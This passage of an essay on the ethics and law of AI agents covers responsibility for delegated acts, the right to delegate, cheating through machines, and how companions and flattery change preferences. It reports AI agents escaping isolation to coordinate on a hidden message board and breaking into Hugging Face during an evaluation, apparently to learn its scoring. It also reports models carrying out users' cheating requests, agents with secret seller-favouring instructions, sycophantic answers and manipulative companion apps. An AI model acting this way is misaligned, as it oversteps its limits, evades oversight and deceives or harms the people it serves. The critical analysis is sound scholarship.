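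Yet Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic output or employment by now. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in July 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so it is too early to say, as the headline does, that he was wrong.

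These results don't support much confidence about social effects. Forecasters were right about total employment because little changed, and they may do worse when something does change. National totals also don't show the effects that matter in the example about flats, such as how long people without AI agents wait for a home.

### Where experts and the public differ

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of prediction) about the next 20 years in the United States. The table gives some of the results from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

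| Share who expect that | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts and the public agree that relationships will suffer, but experts are more likely to think AI will be good overall. Experts may expect larger benefits elsewhere, as their answers on problem-solving suggest, or they may mind the damage to relationships less, which would be a difference in values. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

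Experts also disagree about timing. The same panel considered a system that could outperform very good professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, a median date of 2050. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. The milestones are different, but a city that believed the 2027 forecast would have much less time for trials.

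Another survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence about the source of disagreement. It was carried out at Anthropic and covered American adults and the company's staff. In the survey, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So on jobs, at least, the two groups seem to reason similarly about the effects of AI and to disagree mainly about how much work it will be able to do.

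Unemployment is easy to judge because nearly everyone thinks it is bad. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, but 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. Tests could measure whether people who use agents get worse at bargaining or writing, but not how much that matters if the agents remain available.

### What would settle the question

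A well-designed trial could show how much of the disagreement comes from missing facts. Suppose a city allowed AI letting agents only in randomly chosen districts. Before the trial, residents would predict changes in rents and waiting times and write down which results they would accept. A year later, the city would publish the results and ask residents again which ones they would accept.

If residents who had disagreed now agreed about keeping the agents, their disagreement had come from a lack of facts. If they accepted the same figures but still divided as they would over a new road, their dispute was an old one about fairness and had little to do with AI. Lazar's claim would gain support if many residents couldn't say beforehand what a good result would be, or if the results met their own conditions and still seemed wrong to them for reasons that no familiar theory explained.

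The trial would also test how well effects can be forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they can make good conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow if something else happened. A city needs conditional forecasts because it wants to know what would happen with agents and without them. Usually only one of the two happens, so nobody can check the other forecast. With districts chosen by lot, both would happen at once and both forecasts could be checked, although people searching for flats in several districts would make the comparison less clear.

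For letting agents, the most likely result is a mixture of missing facts and old disputes. AI companions would be a harder test. If a trial found that lonely users felt better but saw less of their friends, a utilitarian would want to know how their well-being changed over the following years. Other residents might have all the figures they asked for and still not know whether to call the trial a success.

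## Who answers for what an agent does on someone's behalf

A city with a complete record of what its AI letting agents did, including every bluff and mistaken promise, would still have to decide who should answer for it. Who is responsible for delegated acts is therefore the second question that divides the five views. People who think only facts are missing can point to the rules societies have had for centuries for lawyers, brokers and employees. People who expect artificial persons can imagine agents that one day answer for themselves. The dispute is about how closely an AI agent resembles a human delegate, and whether the differences mean that nobody answers for some harms.

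### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which we could not fairly blame anyone. A manufacturer answers for an ordinary machine because the machine does what the manufacturer built it to do. But a learning machine changes its behavior as it operates, so its makers can't fully predict or control it.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined one that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers built it to choose its own targets, the commanding officer couldn't control its choice, and nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for wrongful deaths.

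Applied to AI agents, the argument has four premises:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. AI agents will cause some harms that no human being controlled or could have foreseen.
3. We can't fairly blame the agents themselves.
4. Somebody should nevertheless answer for some of these harms.

If all four are true, there are responsibility gaps, which are harms that someone should answer for although no one meets the usual conditions for blame. But "answering" for a harm can mean explaining it, paying for it or deserving blame for it. An insurer, for example, can compensate the victim even when no one deserves blame.

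Johannes Himmelreich, the critic of "democratizing AI", rejected the second premise in a 2019 paper on autonomous weapons. He argued that a commander has control over whether a weapon does harm because he commands it, even if he doesn't choose each target. Similarly, the North Carolina landlord whose AI agent mistakenly granted a tenant extra time didn't foresee that particular email, but anyone who lets a language model write to tenants about rent can foresee that it will sometimes promise the wrong thing. Himmelreich's reply is convincing as long as people can foresee the kind of harm, and they can foresee most kinds that an AI letting agent could cause. Radanliev, in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, likewise traces ethical failures of AI to human design choices and poor arrangements for accountability.

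Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that technology creates responsibility gaps. He argued that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can include demanding reasons and imposing sanctions, and that we can extend parts of it to machines. A tenant can ask her agent why it bluffed and tell it to stop. But *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that punishment can't mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, so responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that build and use it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that deleting a "rogue" chatbot as a punishment would overlook the humans in control. Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, suggests as a compromise that we may call agents accountable so long as everyone understands that this is a useful fiction.

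### The Air Canada chatbot

An airline has already tried something like the responsibility gap as a defence. In November 2022 a customer whose grandmother had died asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which was against the airline's policy. When he sued, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

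*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the case as a sign of the liabilities companies may face and of the need for clear rules. The tribunal, however, needed only an old rule about careless statements to decide it. The chatbot was also simple by today's standards and only gave information, so the case offers little guidance on agents that act.

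Tenants and customers need to be able to rely on what a company's agent promises. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that a company not bound by its agent's promises could keep the profitable contracts the agent made and disown the rest.

### Could an agent answer for itself?

Companies are also a precedent for holding something other than a human being responsible. In a 2021 paper, the philosopher Christian List compared AI systems with group agents such as corporations and states, which also pursue goals and affect the world without being human. He tentatively concluded that some AI systems could become responsible moral agents. In the meantime, he wanted regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had made them capable of acting morally or someone else had been made liable for what they do.

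List and Philip Pettit had earlier set three conditions for holding an agent responsible, and Dai (2024) applies them to AI in *Beyond Personhood*. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. Dai argues that AI systems fail the test, and that even a system able to represent complex moral judgements may lack control over the outcome. She would treat AI as the result of a political process among people.

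Agents that send emails and make payments have more control than the text generators that Dai mostly discussed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think current models already partly have the capacity to form judgements and limit their conduct by moral norms. If an AI letting agent fully met the three conditions and wrongly rejected a family, it might deserve blame, but the family would still have no money from it and no reason to expect better treatment from the landlord. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that if accountability exists to maintain or improve society, we should hold only humans to account.

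A corporation can pay compensation because it owns things. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an "A-corp", partly to identify which AI system did something when systems can't be told apart the way people can. According to the paper, the proposal assumes only that AI systems behave in ways that tend to bring about certain results, not that they have feelings. The philosopher Matthew Oliver objects to giving agents their own interests, arguing that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else.

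### Loyalty, care and obedience

Agency law governs people who act for others (their principals), such as brokers and company directors. It gives them three main duties: to put the principal's interests first (loyalty), to do the work competently (care), and to stay within their instructions (obedience). The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard 2006 summary of American agency law, treats computer programs "at present" as tools of the people who use them, not as agents. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt therefore uses agency law to analyse the problems of AI agents without claiming that it applies to them directly.

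The duties are easy to apply to the tenant's agent, and *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five of them into tests for negotiating agents. An agent must never accept terms worse than its principal's limit, take a binding step without authority, or reveal the principal's secrets, such as the date by which a tenant has to move. It must also not make false factual claims on the principal's behalf, and must pursue available remedies if the other side stalls. However, the benchmark's main measure, "faithful success", covers only the outcome, loyalty, authority and confidentiality, so an agent could lie to the landlord about a cheaper flat and still count as faithful.

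Obedience is harder to test because instructions are always incomplete. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, without saying which platform to use, which customers to target or how to market to them. The law requires a human agent to interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. It also usually bars human agents from appointing subagents without the principal's consent, whereas some AI agents create other agents to help with a task.

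Kolt thinks the usual ways of making agents keep their duties work badly for AI:

- Employers and clients offer bonuses and threaten penalties, but an AI agent doesn't by default care about money, freedom or reputation. Many of its failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus doesn't cure.
- Principals monitor their agents, but no human can follow software that acts much faster than people do. A second AI system could do the monitoring, though it might fail in the same way as the first.
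- Courts and professional bodies punish human agents after the fact. Fines and prison have no obvious equivalent for software, and shutting down an agent may be expensive if a business depends on it.

In one respect AI agents are easier to supervise than people, because developers can make them keep a detailed record of what they do.

We can't enforce the duties against the software, which is a reason to enforce them against companies. Kolt would divide liability among developers, operators and users according to who could have prevented a harm and who can afford to repair it. He warns against excusing people because their agent was autonomous, since this would reward operators for failing to control it. Because AI agents are so unpredictable, he is also unsure about limiting liability to foreseeable harms, as the law generally does for human agents.

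The law has fallen behind most clearly on loyalty. Companies usually give an agent instructions that its user never sees. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent with secret instructions to favour certain sellers. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and never learns that a cheaper option was available. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. But according to the law firm ZwillGen, the developer of an AI agent has no inherent duty of this kind to the agent's users. Legislators could create one using the existing concept of loyalty.

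A loyal agent can still harm other people, so Kolt wants agents to consider wider interests too. He leaves open whose interests they should serve and how they should resolve conflicts, for example when two agents from the same company bargain with each other on behalf of different customers.

### The lawyer's excuse and the mimetic fallacy

Lawyers have thought about this problem for longer than most professions. A defence lawyer may cross-examine a truthful witness to make her look unreliable, which would be cruel in ordinary conversation. Many lawyers defend this by appealing to role morality, the theory that a role can permit or require acts that would otherwise be wrong. The philosopher David Luban replied that this excuse is only as strong as the justification for the system behind the role. In court, that system includes a judge, rules of evidence and usually a lawyer for the other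 side.

This excuse mostly doesn't apply to the tenant's agent, because no judge supervises the bargaining and nobody speaks for the applicants without agents. Even lawyers are forbidden by the American Bar Association's model rules to make false statements of material fact when they negotiate, although by convention a lawyer may misstate how much her client would accept. By that standard, the agent could pretend that the tenant was reluctant to pay the asking rent, but it couldn't falsely claim that there was a cheaper flat across the road.

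That comparison is useful, but an AI agent's duties need not equal those of a human in the same role. Assuming that they must is called the "mimetic fallacy". Some human duties are limited because people get tired and have lives of their own. We don't expect a human letting agent to explain her decision to each of 300 rejected applicants, because it would take her days. An AI agent could do it in minutes, so the same principle of respect for applicants may require more of it.

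The same mistake can occur in law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes two ways of applying human law to agents. Courts could adapt human standards, such as by asking what a "reasonable robot" would do, or developers could design agents to avoid anything that would be illegal for a human. Gabriel and Keeling's article suggests a version of the second as a starting point for oversight, while recognising that the law doesn't cover every case. But *Superintelligence and Law* expresses doubt that obeying existing human law would be enough to make agents behave well. For example, a person may legally apply for fifty flats, but lawmakers had no reason to restrict this before agents could do it quickly, because it took weeks of evenings.

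Human duties can change too. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), once a tool outperforms a professional at a reasonable cost, a duty to take reasonable care can require the professional to use it. But many statutes assign professional duties to a registered natural person, whom software can't simply replace.

We can usually avoid the mimetic fallacy without a new moral theory, by asking what a duty is for and what would serve that purpose when software does the work. This may be harder for duties whose purpose depends on having a human life, which arguably include the duties of friendship.

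### The right to use an agent

The question of who answers for an agent's purchases arises only once a platform gives the agent access. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, including Lazar and Kolt, 2026) defends a "delegation principle". Under this principle, a user who is entitled to use a service should be able to use it through a properly authenticated agent, and there should be a strong presumption against blocking that agent.

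They mainly argue that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own. When a relative makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient, she exercises the patient's authority, so blocking her would block the patient. Platforms may have good reason to stop customers from sharing accounts with other people, because those people might otherwise have paid, but an AI agent gets no private benefit from what it reads and would never have become a customer. On this view, an agent is more like a browser, which users already choose for themselves.

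The principle has limits. An agent may do only what its user has authorised and is allowed to do herself, so it couldn't also collect training data for the company that made it. It must identify itself and show that a user has authorised it. Platforms must disclose how they treat agents. They may restrict agents to prevent concrete harms such as fraud or overloaded servers, but must use the least restrictive means that works. They may also reserve some places, such as support groups, for humans.

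Pattison and colleagues answer several objections:

- *Cost.* Platforms told them that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human for a single request. They would allow restrictions that address a demonstrated burden.
- *Scraping.* Programs collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025, by one estimate. Identification would let platforms block the former and admit the latter.
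- *Advertising.* Agents don't look at adverts, but the law already lets people use ad blockers, and agents could make small payments to publishers instead.
- *Property.* Platforms own their infrastructure, and American law generally doesn't make companies help their rivals. Pattison and colleagues reply that they want to change the law, and that platforms which present themselves as open and neutral shouldn't dictate how people use them.
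- *Inequality.* People with better agents may get better deals. They accept that this is a real concern, but think agents could also reduce the power that platforms have over everyone.

The comparison with medical decisions is weaker than it looks, because the tenant, unlike the patient, can act for herself. The claim about private benefit is also doubtful, since the company behind an agent may profit from every task even if the software doesn't. Some entitlements are also personal. A student entitled to sit an exam can't send someone else, because the exam is meant to test her own ability. A landlord who asks applicants for a personal letter might object to one written by an agent for a similar reason. So the principle is more plausible for buying groceries than for tasks whose value depends on who does them.

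*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defends a narrower right based on economic incentives. If platforms can block any agent, users and developers will invest too little in useful agents, because those agents could be blocked later. But developers will invest too little in safety if users can admit any agent, because other people bear some of the risk. Zhang and Xu would protect only agents that pass a certification test covering matters such as security, record-keeping and the user's ability to revoke permission. Their model shows how this could work better than either extreme, but they don't claim to have estimated its effects in any real dispute.

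The main legal test is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the suit over Perplexity's shopping agent. The federal district court issued a preliminary injunction. Pattison and colleagues think a standard is forming that would require the platform's permission as well as the user's, which would in effect reject the delegation principle. But in March 2026 Reuters reported that a court had temporarily allowed Perplexity's agents on Amazon, and the case was still under review in July. Congress could settle the matter itself, and in June Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on access for AI agents.

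If an agent is just its user's way of doing what she is entitled to do, she can hardly disown it when something goes wrong. A right to delegate should therefore come with responsibility for the harm that results, except where the company's hidden instructions or careless design caused it.

### Cheating through a machine

Delegation could also make people behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the first two studies, participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The 597 people in the first study had no choice about whether to delegate, but the 801 in the second did.

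| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By setting a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The two studies had almost the same results. People cheated more when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it how. Köbis and colleagues think this is because people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and a vague instruction makes that easier to avoid. Even people who had to write explicit rules were less honest than those who reported in person, which the researchers hadn't expected.

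In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. They classified about a quarter of these instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. The researchers then recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and offered them money to comply. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the paper, these human agents complied with 42% of requests for full cheating, compared with 93% for GPT-4.

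The fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, on which they owed 35% to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26% of requests for full cheating, and GPT-4 carried out 61%. This time people requested slightly more cheating from the machine, telling it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

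These figures suggest how dishonest acts could become more common without people becoming less honest, because machines carry out more of the dishonest requests that people already make.

Köbis and colleagues then tried to stop GPT-4 and three other models from cheating. They tested a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that false reports are dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each one either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. Nearly all of these guardrails reduced cheating. The ban in the user's message worked best, cutting the odds that a model would comply with a request to cheat by about 99% in the die-roll task and 94% in the tax task. But someone would have to write a separate ban for every kind of cheating, and users who wanted to cheat would have no reason to include one. The newer models were harder to restrain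 than GPT-4.

The experiments are good evidence that vague instructions create moral distance, the sense that an act is not quite one's own, but weaker evidence that machines create it. No group in the first two studies used the same dial to instruct a human, so a vague request to a human assistant might have had a similar effect. Moral distance also doesn't reduce responsibility. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" can guess what will happen and could have chosen accuracy instead. Some apparent responsibility gaps may therefore be cases where a person chose not to know, and deliberate ignorance has long been no excuse in law or morality.

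These experiments do not settle whether society will become less honest. The stakes were a few cents, the participants had no reputation to protect, and far more capable models have since replaced the ones tested. The total amount of cheating also depends on how often people delegate. Only about half of the participants in the second study chose to use the machine, and 74% of those in the third and fourth said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues note that machines may leave more evidence, which could deter cheats, and that their tasks left out collusion and other social complications.

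The study suggests that private cheating, like government surveillance, has been held in check by people who might refuse to help. If AI agents take over those people's work, developers will have to give the agents a duty to refuse, even though agents have no conscience.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation OpenAI was running. They did serious damage that apparently nobody had asked them to do. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

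One company made the agents, gave them their task and was supposed to keep them isolated, so it is clearly the organisation that should answer first, even though the case at first looks like the responsibility gap that Matthias described. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). That claim concerns the second premise of the gap argument, and a court can examine it by asking what OpenAI knew about its agents and what precautions it took.

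Under agency law, a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, even if the agent goes beyond its authority. That rule might not help if the court decided that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Legislators could then make developers strictly liable, that is, liable without proof of fault, as people who keep wild animals already are.

Strict liability would compensate the victims but might leave nobody to blame. The philosopher John Danaher has called this a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but can find no one who deserves it. He worried that they might then punish the wrong person, such as a junior engineer. The case would also be harder if the 700 agents had belonged to 700 different users, none of whom had been careless.

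### When new law is enough

Most of the problems in this section call for new laws. Legislators can give developers a duty of loyalty to users, require companies to honour what their agents promise, or decide whether platforms must allow agents. If courts find that companies could have prevented serious harms but that no statute makes them liable, the statutes are inadequate. If later experiments confirm that people use vague instructions to cheat, regulators can require interfaces that clearly show users the likely result of their instructions.

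A case would justify new theory only if none of these reforms could resolve it. Suppose an agent did grave harm although its makers, operator and user had all taken every reasonable precaution. The operator compensated the victims in full, but they still felt wronged. We don't usually think we need a new theory when people feel this way after a storm. We might need one if there were good evidence that the agent understood the act was wrong and could have refused, but did it anyway. The agent would then meet List and Pettit's conditions, yet blaming it might achieve nothing, and we couldn't work out from our present ideas about blame what the victims were owed beyond the money.

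Neither the Air Canada case nor the break-in at Hugging Face has reached that point. In both, a company chose to run the system and decided which safeguards to use.

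## Whether people's preferences can measure agents that change those preferences

The third question that divides the five views is whether users' preferences are still a good measure of an agent that changes them. The customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misled knew he had lost money, and Hugging Face knew somebody had broken in, but someone whose AI companion has changed what he wants may have no complaint. People who think only facts are missing can propose finding out whether users are satisfied. That works for a tenant whose agent finds her a flat, because she wants much the same flat before and after the search. It works less well for an agent that advises or befriends someone for a year.

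### Two sets of ratings

Suppose a man gives a score out of ten to a life with an AI companion and another to a life without one. He does this before he has ever used a companion, and again after a year of talking to one every day.

| When he rates them | Life with the companion | Life without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before using it | 3 | 7 |
| After a year | 8 | 4 |

At first he thinks the companion would make his life worse by four points, but a year later he thinks losing it would make his life worse by the same amount. Averaging his earlier and later ratings gives each life 5.5, so the average can't show which is better.

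By his earlier ratings, the companion is bad for him. This standard stops a company from succeeding merely by changing its customers' preferences, but it also holds people to what they wanted before they knew better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A man wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI assistant that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

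Judged by his later ratings, the companion is a success, but so is any product that changes its users enough. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant aims at her eventual satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up eating badly and truly content. They argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback comes close to judging by later preferences. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can score well by winning them over.

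We could also judge each year by how he rates it during that year. Suppose that with the companion he rates the first year 3 and every later year 8, so *n* years total 3 + 8(*n* − 1), or 8*n* − 5. Without it, his preferences don't change and he rates every year 7, for a total of 7*n*. The total is then higher with the companion if he keeps it for more than five years. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once. If ratings after the change are higher on average in the long run, an AI system that maximises them over a long enough period has an incentive to cause the change, even if the person initially opposes it. Maximising ratings over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem, because it can favour clickbait that users later resent.

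Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a flaw in each. The most cautious one permits an AI system to influence a person only if every set of preferences the person might come to have favours the result over life without the system. The companion fails this test because of his earlier ratings. But if we took the companion away after a year, his later ratings would count against removing it, so the standard tends to protect whichever situation we treat as normal.

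We can't tell from the numbers alone which ratings to trust. A heavy drinker might rate sober life 3 and drinking 7, then rate sober life 8 and drinking 4 after a year without alcohol, and most of us would trust his later ratings. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that looks sinister or welcome, depending on the story that goes with it.

### Where a preference came from

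The drinker and the companion's user differ in how their preferences changed. Philosophers have written about this under the name "adaptive preferences". In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster discussed the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He argued that satisfying a preference is poor evidence of well-being if the person formed it, without noticing, to fit what was available. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum similarly argued that people who have been poor all their lives may learn to want little, so a survey of their satisfaction will understate what they lack.

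The companion's user has adapted to something a company sells, so his case is closer to the one the economist John Kenneth Galbraith discussed in 1958. Galbraith argued that if producers create the wants they satisfy, they can't justify their products by pointing to those wants. Friedrich Hayek replied that hardly anyone would want novels if nobody had written any, and that this doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek was right that a preference can be valuable even if a supplier created it. But we also need to know how the supplier created it, for example whether the man learned something about himself or the company tuned the companion to make leaving hard. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when users said goodbye.

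However, it is easy to dismiss other people's preferences as adaptive. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that non-disabled people often do this when disabled people say their lives are good. Someone who tells a housebound man that he doesn't really enjoy his AI companion may be making the same mistake.

Under a reflective standard, what counts is what he would want after thinking calmly about both lives with full information. This rules out preferences that rest on ignorance or impulse. But he has to reflect with some set of values, and his values are what changed. He may even reflect by talking with the companion. Regret is a useful sign here, although someone whose values have changed completely will have nothing to regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found users of Anthropic's Claude who had sent messages it drafted for them and later wrote things like "it wasn't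 me".

An objective standard measures his life by goods such as friendship, health and knowledge instead of by his ratings. By that standard, if he now sees his friends half as often, his life has become worse in one respect, whatever he says about it. Nussbaum's list of capabilities could support this judgement. But it is hard to justify such a list to a man who disagrees with it, and to decide whether evenings with the companion count as friendship.

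### Guardians of attention

Lazar's hopeful example of an agent that would respect reflective preferences is an "attention guardian", which would choose what a person sees online. Current recommendation systems learn mostly from behaviour, so they pick up revealed preferences, meaning what people's choices show they want. If a woman clicks on furious political posts, she gets more of them. A guardian could ask her what she would like to want. If she said she wanted to follow the election without getting angry, it could read each post and judge whether it suits her. Lazar would let it be modestly paternalistic as long as it was open about this.

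A guardian that understands posts and talks to its user also relies less on tracking what millions of other people click on, so it wouldn't have to belong to a big platform. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues make this point in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, as part of a wider argument that current recommender systems rely on surveillance, concentrate power and weaken users' control.

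The guardian would help someone whose clicks conflict with what she wants on reflection. It would do less for the man in the example, who gives considered answers both times. The guardian can also change people's values by asking about them, since it chooses the questions and may suggest answers. Like the companion, it could slowly change a user into someone who approves of it.

### Liking and wanting

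The best evidence that AI companions change what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

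In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But people with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6.0 points) and intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points). These versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

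Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking for the AI changed and whether they came to want it more. The researchers judged wanting from participants' sadness at the end of conversations.

| | Liked it more over time | Liked it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Did not want it more | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The study treats wanting more while liking less as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed this pattern. Among participants who also discussed emotional topics, it was one extra person in every 11. Feeling sad when a conversation ends is far from addiction, but the result shows that people's later preferences can conflict with their later enjoyment. The man who rates life with his companion 8 may enjoy it, or he may mainly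 dread losing it, and a single rating doesn't distinguish the two.

Other trials have found little effect on loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores were no better. In a trial of the well-being app Flourish, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reported very small benefits for students, with standardised effects of −0.03 on loneliness and 0.04 on belonging.

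Heavy use looks worse, though the evidence is weaker. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent longer on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with less time with other people in person and, through that, with slightly lower well-being (an indirect effect of about −0.02). But some people may have turned to AI companions because they were already losing touch with friends.

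The trials show that a few weeks with an AI companion can change how much people want one without making their lives measurably better, so continued use isn't proof of benefit. They don't show that companions make most people lonelier.

### Flattering answers

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They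 also rated the model's answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. In a three-week study, people who used a sycophantic model became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they grew less satisfied with their real social lives. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood. In *Tailored to you*, a trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model every day for five days. Repeated use changed how close they felt to the model more than tailoring it to them did.

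Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe cases of each kind in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got more approval than average. The researchers suggest that users may prefer these conversations in the short term, or may really want to defer to someone else's judgement.

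Flattery is the clearest case against judging AI agents by their users' approval, because the same flattery causes both the approval and the harm. When a user asks about a quarrel, the user's rating also leaves out the other person, who may never get an apology. We don't need a new theory to object to this. In an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, Plutarch complained that flatterers encourage our faults, and his complaint applies well to agents that flatter their users.

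### Persuasion, open and secret

An agent could also change its user's politics. Earlier experiments showed that chatbots are good at this when people deliberately argue with them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and that 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinions.

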